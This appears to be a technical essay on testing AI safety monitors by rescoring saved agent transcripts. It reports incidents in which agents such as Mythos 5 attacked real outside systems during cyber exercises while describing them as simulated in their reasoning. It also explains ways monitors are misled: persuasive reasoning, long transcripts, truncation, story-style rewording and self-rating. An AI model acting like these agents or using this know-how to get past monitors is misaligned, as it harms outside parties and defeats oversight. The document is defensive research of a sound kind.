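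Many of those turns came before the agent reached the internet, when it was still doing what the exercise asked. The classifiers would have prevented the incidents by stopping the exercises, and Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. In July, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The later test supports this for the cyber classifiers, but it does not show that they can tell an attack on a practice target from one on a stranger's system. Comparing their flag rates before and after each agent left the exercise would have tested that.

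Auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 and only 7% of those by an internal research model. Auto mode has instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag work, and Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic counts the first two incidents as caught and the third as mostly missed.

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing which actions auto mode denied in each run. The Opus 4.7 transcript has about 2,070 actions, and about 150 of them belong to the attack on a real company. If the 55% refers to the whole run, auto mode denied about 1,000 actions outside that attack, most of them work against the practice target. If it refers only to the attack, auto mode denied about 80 actions, and the figure doesn't measure false alarms.

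Auto mode can stop a run even if it denies only a small share of actions, because it halts the agent at the twentieth denial, if not before. If the 7% refers to all of the research model's 1,330 or so actions, that is about 93 denials. If they were spread evenly, the twentieth would come near action 290, long before the agent began breaking into outside systems at around action 770. If most of them came late, the harm would have come before the halt. This estimate also holds only if the agent would have continued as recorded after each denial. Anthropic concluded that such a low rate might not have reliably prevented harm.

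Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but gives neither flag rates nor a false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters because even a monitor that ended every cybersecurity run would catch the behaviour reliably. Anthropic has resumed its internal cybersecurity evaluations with the new monitoring in place, which is some indirect evidence that the monitors don't end most runs, since the evaluations would then hardly be practical.

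### Showing and hiding the agent's reasoning

The offline monitor, which produced the most informative result, is Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt, followed by a filter. Anthropic uses it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning, leaving only the user's turns, the tool calls and the tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

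The actions were the same both times, so the difference came from the reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor took this to mean that the actions were permitted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described incoming tool results as part of a simulation 72% of the time and clearly treated them as signs of the real internet only 1% of the time. Yet when Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. The monitor saw this evidence in both tests, but gave it far less weight when it could also read Mythos 5's claims that the results were simulated.

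It is not clear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tool's output suggested that the systems were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up. Whether the model was sincere hardly matters for the monitor, because a sincere mistake can mislead it as easily as a rationalisation can.

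The agent's reasoning also influenced people. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it had written. If, in July, a team had labelled the actions by following the agent's reasoning, it might have marked many of them as harmless parts of an exercise. The monitor's 1% would then have seemed to agree with the labels. Labels for a test like this need to be based on what the actions did to outside systems.

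Hiding the reasoning had the opposite effect on the research model's transcript, so it is not a general remedy. The monitor flagged this incident when it could see the reasoning, but probably only because the agent eventually noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor did not flag the remaining user turns, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to recognise from the transcript alone. A tool result can show that a server is real without showing that its owner never agreed to take part.

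Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, though it assumed that it had permission. When the transcript included this reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack. The monitor caught the two agents that at some point described their targets as real and missed the one that kept calling its targets simulated. Three transcripts are too few to establish a pattern. But a monitor that depends this heavily on the agent's own description will do worst on agents that misdescribe what they are doing, and measuring its miss rate on more candid agents will not reveal this weakness.

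One response is to run the monitor both ways and flag an action if either version flags it. This would have caught all three incidents in these transcripts, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each version flagged 0.5% of harmless actions, the two together would flag between 0.5% and 1%. The actual increase in false alarms is unknown because Anthropic reports no results on harmless runs.

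Without harmless runs for comparison, the 50% could also mean that the monitor flags any hacking once the transcript contains no excuse for it. The research model's transcript is evidence against this, because it is also full of hacking and the monitor did not flag it without the reasoning. The 1% is ambiguous too. If it refers to all of the run's 1,880 or so actions, the monitor raised about 19 flags, which is more than enough if it ends a task at the first one. If it sends its flags to reviewers instead, they may be uninformative, because a monitor that also flags 1% of harmless actions would produce as many on any run of that length. Scoring a few long exercises that stayed within bounds would help to settle both questions.

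Anthropic concludes that if a monitor reads reasoning, developers need to test it against this kind of persuasion. Rescoring works well for this because a tester can change the reasoning and leave the actions alone. For the branch accident, the tester could score the delete command with the original reasoning, with no reasoning, and with an added claim that the user had confirmed nobody needs the remote branches. If the added claim lowers the score, the monitor is accepting it when it could have checked the user's messages. The tester should make similar edits to harmless runs to see whether a monitor that ignores such claims raises more false alarms.

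Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario could supply more transcripts for such tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those it treated the infrastructure, or the people and companies it dealt with, as fake in its reasoning. They were fake in the simulation. But if a developer labelled the actions harmless for that reason and tuned a monitor on those labels, the monitor would learn to accept the claim that misled it in the real incident.

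### Hindsight in incident tests

Rescoring the transcript of an incident is a good way to check whether a monitor now catches a failure that previously went unnoticed. The transcript can then go on the must-catch list.

Testing monitors on these transcripts cannot provide a general miss rate, partly because there are so few incidents. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is 44% to 100% for three catches out of three, and 21% to 94% for auto mode's two out of three. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the incidents are not independent. All of them happened in evaluations from the same outside partner, with internet access that neither company knew about.

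For the new live monitors, hindsight is a bigger problem than the small number of incidents. Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access, so catching those same incidents was close to a design requirement. The cyber classifiers, auto mode and the offline monitor provide fairer evidence, because Anthropic had not built them for this failure. Their results also varied more. The classifiers caught all three incidents, while auto mode and the offline monitor each missed one.

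The offline monitor will lose this advantage. Anthropic plans to make the monitor harder to mislead with biased reasoning. In the meantime, the company runs an additional classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these. If the developers use the Mythos 5 transcript to improve the monitor, they will need different transcripts to test whether the fix works more widely.

The fourth incident could be one of them if the developers have not used it. Its agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. A monitor that had learned to flag only talk of simulations might not flag this reasoning. Near misses are another source. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found models exploiting several faults in their test environments without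 compromising anything outside.

AISI's tests supply cases from a different environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so a monitor could not treat access alone as a sign of misbehaviour. The other 34 runs could serve as harmless examples of the same model doing the same task, if a review confirmed that they stayed within bounds. Hindsight may affect these cases too, because AISI published its report on August 4, in the same month that Anthropic was improving its monitoring.

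An incident test also assumes that the monitor would have been running. In the original runs, the models worked without the safeguards of the released versions, so it made no difference how well those safeguards would have performed. An offline monitor that read the finished transcript would also have been too late to prevent the installations of the Mythos 5 package, because the package was online for less than an hour and the run continued after outside machines had installed it.

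### METR's review of the monitoring evidence

The offline monitoring also appears in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

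Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. The incident tests support this view, since the offline monitor would probably have missed the incident that concerns Anthropic most.

The review did not test the monitors. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. A separate agreement gives METR much wider access to investigate the four incidents, including access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Those transcripts could supply test cases that the monitors' developers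 did not help choose.

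## Changes in prompt, format and visible context

Hiding Mythos 5's reasoning from the offline monitor raised the share of actions it flagged from about 1% to about 50%, although the actions were the same. Other changes to a monitor's input can also alter its verdicts, and teams often make them for unrelated reasons. For example, an update to the agent software may rename a field, or an engineer may shorten old tool results to save money. Each row below changes only how the branch accident is presented to the monitor.

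| Change | In the branch example | Possible effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Message role | The delete command moves from the agent's turn to a user message | It looks like something the user supplied |
| Tool-call syntax | A plain command line replaces a structured call | Arguments go missing in the conversion |
| Order | The delete command appears before the list of branches | The agent seems to have deleted branches without looking |
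| Truncation | Only the last three entries remain | The vague request is gone |
| Summary | "Removed stale branches" replaces the command | Nothing shows that the branches were remote |
| Tool results removed | The list of branches is missing | The monitor cannot tell whether the agent invented a name |
| New monitor prompt | An exception moves to the top of the rules | The verdict changes although the policy has not |

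The agent never sees the monitor's copy of the transcript, so these changes would not have affected its actions. Old recordings should therefore be good test material, but they can still give misleading results if the monitor's verdict depends on who wrote the action, or if the new input needs something the recording lacks.

### Self-attribution bias

A simple way to monitor an agent is to ask it a follow-up question about what it has just done. This is also cheap, because the server can reuse its stored work on the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed that models judge an action more leniently in this arrangement than when they see the same action in a new conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements:

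- **New conversation:** a user message contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the action and rates it in a single response.

They also varied whether the model rating an action had written it. In one setting, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

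Khullar and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose most for the faulty patches, so moving the threshold could not fully make up for the loss of discrimination.

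In another setting, comments planted in the code told the model to write something insecure, and Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which it complied, so any approval was a mistake. In one test, monitors were five times as likely to approve these patches when the format implied that the monitor had written them. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

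Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. In a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias came from the structure of the conversation. Giving one model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why fixed examples can hide the bias

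Suppose a team tests a self-monitoring agent on saved patches that another model wrote, inserting each patch as the agent's previous turn, exactly as in the live system, and then asking for a rating. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches this way, the area under the curve was 0.99. A team with that result would conclude that asking in the same conversation works as well as asking in a new one, and might choose it because it is cheaper. A threshold based on those ratings could then let through too many of the agent's own mistakes.

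GPT-5 wrote the patches in both cases and only the monitor differed, so the higher figure could reflect a difference between the two models rather than a monitor's bias towards its own work. Better evidence comes from tests in which each model rated its own patches and those of every other model. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own work. However, ratings also shifted on 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, such as scam emails and fake system warnings, which none of the tested models had written.

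The bias still appeared when Khullar and colleagues inserted a model's own saved output as its previous turn, so the problem is which model wrote the recording. To test a self-monitoring agent, a team needs recordings by the same model, placed in the same turn and followed by the same question as in the live system. If the team upgrades that model, the old recordings become *off-policy*, meaning that a different model from the one under test produced them. Until the team records new runs, a replay can make the upgraded monitor look better than it is.

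A safer design copies the action into a new conversation, inside a user message. This avoids the bias and makes other models' recordings more useful as tests, but the server can no longer reuse the computation it already did on the agent's conversation.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models that are now more than a generation old. They did not test long sessions or sessions where a summary had replaced older messages, so the size of the bias in a day-long coding run is unknown.

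### Choosing what the monitor reads

Someone still has to decide which parts of the transcript a monitor in a separate conversation receives. Anthropic compared three inputs for auto mode's classifier.

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse on the real overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested |

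Anthropic suggests that the monitor did worse with the longer input because that input was harder to read and gave the agent more room to present its actions favourably. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because it added the agent's messages and the tool results together. Adding them one at a time would show whether the agent's account or the extra length made the monitor perform worse. Anthropic also published no figures for the three versions, and its test set was small.

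However, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that monitors often do better with less information about the agent, which it calls the "less-is-more effect".

The tool-calls-only version would have performed best if judged only on harmful actions. But without the user's messages, a deletion the user requested looks the same as one the agent chose.

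A tool call can also contain the agent's own account of what it is doing. Claude Code's calls can include a description, which Anthropic removes along with the agent's other prose. A team that intended only to change the syntax could move that description into a field that the classifier reads. The classifier would then see remarks such as "delete stale branches, safe to remove", so the visible context would have changed too.

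### Subagents and the order of events

Message roles also affect who appears to have authorised an action. When one agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction becomes the user message in the subagent's transcript. A monitor that reads only this transcript will treat the task as authorised, even if the real user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while the context still shows that this agent chose the task. Testing that check requires a recording of the first agent's conversation.

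Joining the main agent's transcript to a subagent's can create a different problem by placing outputs after text that the model had not seen when it wrote them. *QwenGyre* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on long tasks, examines one Claude Code run that split into ten message histories. The main agent and its five subagent calls began from different instructions, and two of the histories were summaries.

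In the joined version, a monitor might see a warning in the main conversation followed by a subagent's deletion, so the subagent would appear to have ignored a warning it never received. An offline monitor can still read both histories if each is labeled and the recording shows where the delegation took place. A live monitor's test input should contain only what had happened by the time of its decision. In the branch example, it should not include the server's confirmation that the branches are gone.

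### When the input no longer holds the evidence

Removing distracting text can help a monitor, but removing the one fact that distinguishes harm from harmless work sets a limit that no prompt can overcome. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, expresses the limit as

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags and the share of harmless cases that it passes. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the monitor's possible inputs differ between harmful and harmless runs. It is 1 if no input could come from both kinds of run, and 0 if every input is equally likely in both. When TV is 0, the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

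Xu tested this with an assistant that tells a customer a personal detail that may belong to someone else. When nothing in the text showed whose detail it was, nine models did no better than chance. In other cases the detail was the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models' balanced accuracy averaged only 60.9%.

In a related test on such mismatches, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised the average score from 58.9% to 83.8%. This instruction did not help when the text held no evidence. In those cases, the models needed both the customer's stored record and a rule for comparing it with the answer. Six models given both got every case right. With the record alone, the score was only 68.2%.

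A new prompt can make a monitor use evidence it had overlooked, but it cannot restore evidence that the conversion removed. If the tool results are missing from the branch transcript, a monitor cannot reliably tell a name on the server's list from an invented one, whatever its prompt.

### Testing changes that should not matter

Some changes are meant to have no effect on any verdict. To test one, a team applies it to a set of transcripts, rescores them and counts the changed verdicts. The team also has to rerun the original input, because some verdicts change at random even when the input stays the same.

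In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the agent transcripts fixed and reworded the safety policy in the prompt. They changed the sentence structure, substituted synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and its default rule. The last two columns show how far the share of verdicts that changed after rewording exceeded the share that changed on a rerun.

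| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra, exceptions moved | Extra, all three rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were noise, but without the reruns it would have looked very sensitive to wording. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge tested, rewording produced no more changes than the reruns did. Stronger monitors may therefore cope better with rewording, but one model is not enough to establish this.

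A monitor that ignored the policy would also pass a rewording test. Weng and colleagues therefore replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. It changed 32% to 71% of them, nearly all from unsafe to safe. When they added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and review notes, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but much of that could be noise, given how often the model changes its verdict on a rerun.

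Malformed answers can hide an effect. Gemini 3 Flash gave malformed answers for 153 reworded policies, and counting those as changed verdicts raises its extra changes from 7.6% to 26.6%.

A team usually writes a new monitor prompt to change some verdicts, so it needs the full comparison of versions, with miss rates and false alarm rates. Changing a prompt's length can also affect performance, even when the idea stays the same. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) trained a monitor with a short instruction and found that it scored higher with a longer one (0.942 against 0.922). A smaller monitor did no better with the longer instruction. The scores are the area under the ROC curve at false alarm rates up to 20%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1.

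Changing the format of a monitor's answer can affect its performance more than rewording the question. Before any training, another model scored 0.698 on the same measure when Ferrao and Kumar read its probabilities for "harmful" and "harmless", but only 0.486 when it wrote a score from 0 to 10. A team that changes the answer format in effect has a new monitor and needs to set its threshold again.

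### Layout and style

The evidence on changes to the judged text itself is weaker. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, changed only blank lines, spaces or indentation in model responses. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful outputs, four judges matched the expected verdict on 68% of unchanged copies and 72% of paraphrases, but 50% to 62% of responses with changed layout. They conclude that changes in layout affect judges more than paraphrasing does.

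On another safety benchmark, FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered agreement much more than layout changes did, to 58% compared with 73% to 83%. Dev and colleagues started from only ten responses per benchmark, so a few cases could account for either pattern. Their results are a reason to include blank lines and indentation in a format test, but they do not show how large the effect will be.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested larger changes of style. Rewriting model responses as stories raised the miss rates of three safety classifiers by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points, although people's judgements of the responses hardly changed. Reformatting the responses as bullet points slightly improved the performance of all four classifiers tested. The paper tested responses rather than agent transcripts, but its results suggest caution with summaries, which turn a list of actions into a narrative.

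Format tests also need harmful edits, to check that the monitor still reacts to content. Dev and colleagues had a model edit 16 agent transcripts to make them break the scoring rules. Three judges gave the right verdict on 14 of the 16, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. People had to correct messages in 14 of the edited transcripts, so a model may not be able to produce such edits without help.

### An example of a format test

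In a hypothetical test, a team replaces the structured tool calls in 100 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts with plain command lines. Running the monitor twice on the old format changes 6 of the 300 verdicts, or 2%. Switching to the new format changes 24, or 8%, which is about six percentage points more than the usual noise.

| | Flagged before, passed now | Passed before, flagged now |
|---|---|---|
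| Harmful transcripts | 14 | 3 |
| Harmless transcripts | 2 | 5 |

Of the 100 harmful transcripts, the monitor now misses 14 that it caught before and catches three that it missed before, a net loss of 11. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference (exact McNemar test, *p* ≈ 0.01).

The team reads the 14 lost catches and finds that the new format cuts off 11 of the commands after 80 characters. One is a command like this:

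`git push origin --delete old-login old-search old-menu fix-typo test-cache production`

The 80-character limit cuts the text off partway through "production", the only name that shows the deletion is serious. The team had treated the format change as a new syntax, but it also removed evidence. After the team removes the limit and rescores every transcript, the monitor misses three harmful cases it caught before and catches three it had missed.

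The team still has to read those six because, although the miss rate has returned to its original value, one of the three losses could be on the must-catch list. A format that changes many verdicts equally in both directions can leave the miss rate unchanged and still be unreliable on individual cases.

### Transcript length

Monitors can miss dangerous actions in long transcripts even when the transcripts contain all the evidence. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely include any longer than 100,000. When they placed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before subtly dangerous actions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed those actions 2 to 30 times as often as when the actions appeared alone.

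Harmless activity after the action made detection harder too, and actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to find. A monitor that reads only finished sessions may therefore miss an action it would have caught if the transcript had ended right after it. Checking the transcript at several points helped. Reminders to look for dangerous actions also helped, but they failed on subtle attacks with a lot of text before and after them. Letting the monitor reason more usually helped as well.

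Longer transcripts can also make monitors too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) added harmless emails and file searches to transcripts of an agent making bank transfers, and had seven Claude models rate their suspicion from 1 to 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap in scores between harmful and harmless transcripts shrank almost to zero above 50,000 tokens. Some standard monitors even scored harmless transcripts higher than harmful ones. A team that tests length only on harmful transcripts would miss this problem.

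Some test sets leave out long transcripts. The suite that Ferrao and Kumar used excludes transcripts over 28,000 tokens, which removed 650 of the 1,500 transcripts from one of its benchmarks. If a live monitor reads longer sessions, its miss rate on such a suite may be lower than its miss rate in live use.

A team can lengthen its recordings by inserting harmless activity from other sessions around the harmful action. Scoring the original and lengthened versions isolates the effect of length better than comparing short tasks with long ones. But the joined text may look unnatural. In *Paranoid Monitors*, the longest transcripts in three of the four groups used a very different mix of tools from the originals. The team therefore still needs some real long sessions, especially for harm that an agent spreads over many steps.

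### Cutting and summarising

Truncation may remove the user's instructions or an early part of the harm, so a test has to apply the live system's exact truncation rule. Keeping the last 50,000 tokens is different from keeping the user's messages and the most recent tool calls, even if both fit the same limit.

Another option is to summarise the transcript before rating it. *Paranoid Monitors* describes a two-stage monitor in which one model lists the relevant facts and a second rates only that list. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of harm in transcripts over 50,000 tokens. Part of the gain may come from better instructions, because the first model had a separate prompt for each kind of harm, while the ordinary monitor had only a general one.

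The method also reduced refusals. On transcripts in which an agent split a large payment into smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to give a verdict in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on length. It often mistook the task for a request to help launder money. Neutral instructions to extract facts avoided this, but the resulting list was sometimes so neutral that the second model did not recognise the split payments as suspicious.

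### When to convert old recordings and when to record again

A team can convert an old recording if it contains enough information for code to produce the text that the live monitor would have received at that moment. This is possible for most changes to field names, tool-call syntax and truncation rules. Recordings don't need to be converted for a new monitor prompt if they contain everything the prompt refers to.

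One check is to convert a transcript to the new format and back. If the result differs from the original, the conversion has lost something. The loss may be harmless, such as a missing colour code, or serious, such as a missing end of a command. If the two match, no information is missing, but the new layout may still change the monitor's scores, so the team also has to rescore the transcripts.

The pipeline in *TrajLong* removes formatting noise, but it also changes the content by clarifying users' instructions and refining tool responses. These changes may make better training data, but they would spoil the branch transcript as a monitor test. If the cleaned-up request read "delete my old local branches", it would remove the ambiguity that the monitor was supposed to notice. In tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, adding one sentence of that kind removed most of Claude Code's misses.

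Summaries that only the monitor reads fall in between. A team that still has the full transcript can run the new summariser on it, preferably several times because the wording will vary. If only an old summary remains, the team can't recover the commands that the summary left out.

New recordings are necessary when the monitor will read information missing from the old transcripts, such as tool results or the order of simultaneous calls. They are also necessary when the change affects what the agent reads. For example, if a summary replaces the agent's older messages and omits an instruction, the agent may act differently, and converting the old transcript will not show those actions.

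While changing formats, the team can record the monitor's input from the same live runs in both the old and new formats. They can then convert each old-format record and compare the result with the new-format one. Any difference reveals a fault in the converter before the team uses it on the rest of the archive.

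## What old transcripts show about a new agent model

When a developer replaces an agent's model but keeps the same text-reading monitor, rescoring the old transcripts gives the same miss rate as before, apart from noise, because neither the monitor nor its input has changed. The result therefore cannot reflect anything the new agent does. An agent that monitors itself is an exception, because its new model is also a new monitor. To predict the miss rate on the new agent, the developer has to combine the old transcripts with information about how the new agent behaves.

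### How the miss rate depends on the agent

A miss rate is an average over the harmful transcripts that an agent produces:

miss rate = Σ P(*τ*) × P(monitor misses *τ*)

Here *τ* is one harmful transcript, P(*τ*) is the chance that a harmful run by this agent produces it, and the sum covers every harmful transcript the agent could produce. For a monitor that reads only text, a new agent changes the first factor but not the second. The formula is easier to use with transcripts grouped by type of behaviour:

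miss rate = Σ (share of type *k*) × (miss rate on type *k*)

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of runs with destructive commands and 40% of runs with data leaks disguised as ordinary web requests. If 90% of the old agent's harmful runs involve destructive commands and 10% involve disguised leaks, the monitor misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% of them. If the new agent's harmful runs split evenly between the two types, the monitor misses 22.5%, although it is as good at catching each type as before.

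A monitor can have a higher miss rate on a new agent and still miss fewer harmful runs. If the old agent did something harmful in 100 of every million runs and the monitor missed 8.5% of those, it missed an average of 8.5 per million runs. If the new agent does something harmful in only 20 and the monitor misses 22.5% of those, the average falls to 4.5.

An agent's harmful behaviour can change in three ways.

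| Change in the agent | Example | Can reweighting correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known behaviours in new proportions | More data leaks, fewer deletions | Yes, if the team can estimate the new proportions |
| Known behaviours in a new style | Deletes the branches through a script, without comment | Only if the record holds enough examples of the new style |
| Behaviours absent from the record | Persuades another agent to delete the branches | No |

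### Reweighting by type

To correct for new proportions, a team counts some old transcripts more heavily than others. Suppose its test set has 180 harmful transcripts of type A, of which the monitor misses 9, and 20 of type B, of which it misses 8. To represent an even split, the team weights each type A transcript by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and each type B transcript by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The weighted miss rate is 22.5%.

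This estimate is less precise than you would expect from the size of the test set, because half of it now depends on 20 transcripts. A rough 95% interval is 12% to 33%. Collecting more type B transcripts would narrow the interval, but more type A transcripts would hardly help.

The team also needs to know what share of the new agent's harmful runs belongs to each type, but it can't read this directly from the monitor's flags because the monitor catches some types more often than others. If the new agent produces 100 harmful runs of each type, the monitor will flag about 95 of type A and 60 of type B, so type B will seem to account for 39% of the harmful runs instead of half. Dividing each count by the monitor's catch rate for that type gives the correct shares.

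That correction assumes the monitor's error rate on each type has stayed the same. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a similar correction on a language model that judged which of two chat answers people preferred. They varied the proportions of the two possible outcomes in the data used to measure the judge's errors, and the corrected estimates averaged within 0.7 percentage points of the truth. Individual estimates were typically off by about six points, because the judge was not very accurate and the correction magnifies small mistakes in its measured error rates.

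The monitor's miss rate for a type of action may not carry over to a new agent that works in a different style. For example, the old agent might write "deleting the remote branches" before it does so, while the new one puts the same command in the middle of a long script. The monitor may miss far more of the scripted deletions. Griffin and colleagues' tests showed how large such differences can be. If the old transcripts contain some scripted deletions, the team can treat them as a separate type and give them more weight. If they contain none, the team has no miss rate to use for scripted deletions.

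Error rates sometimes carry over between models. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used a strong model's scores to calibrate a cheap judge on answers from a Llama model. On average, the calibrated scores stayed accurate for a larger Llama model and for the same model with a different prompt. For a model told to give poor, confusing answers, the scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model answered the same questions, so only the style and quality of the answers could have caused the error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking 50 to 200 freshly labelled cases from each new model before reusing a calibration.

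### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives each transcript its own weight, so the team does not have to sort behaviour into types. The method belongs to off-policy evaluation, a part of reinforcement learning that uses records of one decision-maker to estimate how another would perform. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents it as a correction for data that came from the wrong policy. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

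Let *aₜ* be what the agent writes at step *t*, including its tool call, and let *hₜ* be everything it has read and written before that. The probability of a whole transcript is a product:

P(*τ*) = P(task) × Π P(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) × P(resultₜ | *hₜ*, *aₜ*)

The symbol Π means that the terms after it are multiplied together for every step. Only P(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) depends on the agent's model. The other terms describe the task and the tools, so they cancel when the new agent's probability is divided by the old agent's. What remains is the weight:

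*w*(*τ*) = Π P_new(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) ÷ P_old(*aₜ* | *hₜ*)

Suppose the old agent had a 20% chance of writing the recorded list command and then a 10% chance of writing the recorded delete command. If the new agent's chances are 40% and 20%, the transcript has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, so it counts four times. The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the harmful transcripts the monitor missed divided by the total weight of all harmful transcripts.

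The method depends on several assumptions:

- The new agent gets the same mix of tasks, and the tools respond in the same way. If a live monitor can block actions, its blocks are part of what the agent sees, so they must follow the same rule too.
- The old agent had at least some chance of doing whatever the new agent might do. This is the coverage condition. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that even when it holds, a limited record may contain no examples of some actions that matter.
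- The team knows both agents' probabilities for every recorded step.
- The transcripts are a random sample of the old agent's runs, or the team knows how likely each run was to enter the test set.

Many monitor test sets don't meet the last condition. Weighting a collection of incidents corrects for the change of agent but not for how people found them.

### Why the weights fail on long runs

Multiplying many ratios makes the weights very uneven. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted transcripts that would give about the same precision:

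effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

With *n* equal weights it is *n*, and if one transcript has nearly all the weight it is close to 1.

Suppose the logarithms of the ratios at each step are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.3. The new agent is then typically about a third more likely, or a quarter less likely, to write the recorded step than the old agent was. Over *T* steps the logarithms add up, so the log of the weight has a variance of *Tσ*². The fraction of the sample that remains effective is the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights, which is exp(−*Tσ*²) for these log-normal weights.

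| Steps in the run | Effective fraction | Effective number out of 200 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 81 |
| 20 | 17% | 33 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01% | Essentially none |

In practice the ratios are rarely independent. For example, if the new model consistently writes shorter comments, its ratios tend to move in the same direction at every step, which makes the weights even more uneven.

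Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved more generally that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence adds up over the steps of a run. If each step contributed 0.5, a run of 50 steps would need about e²⁵, or 70 billion, transcripts.

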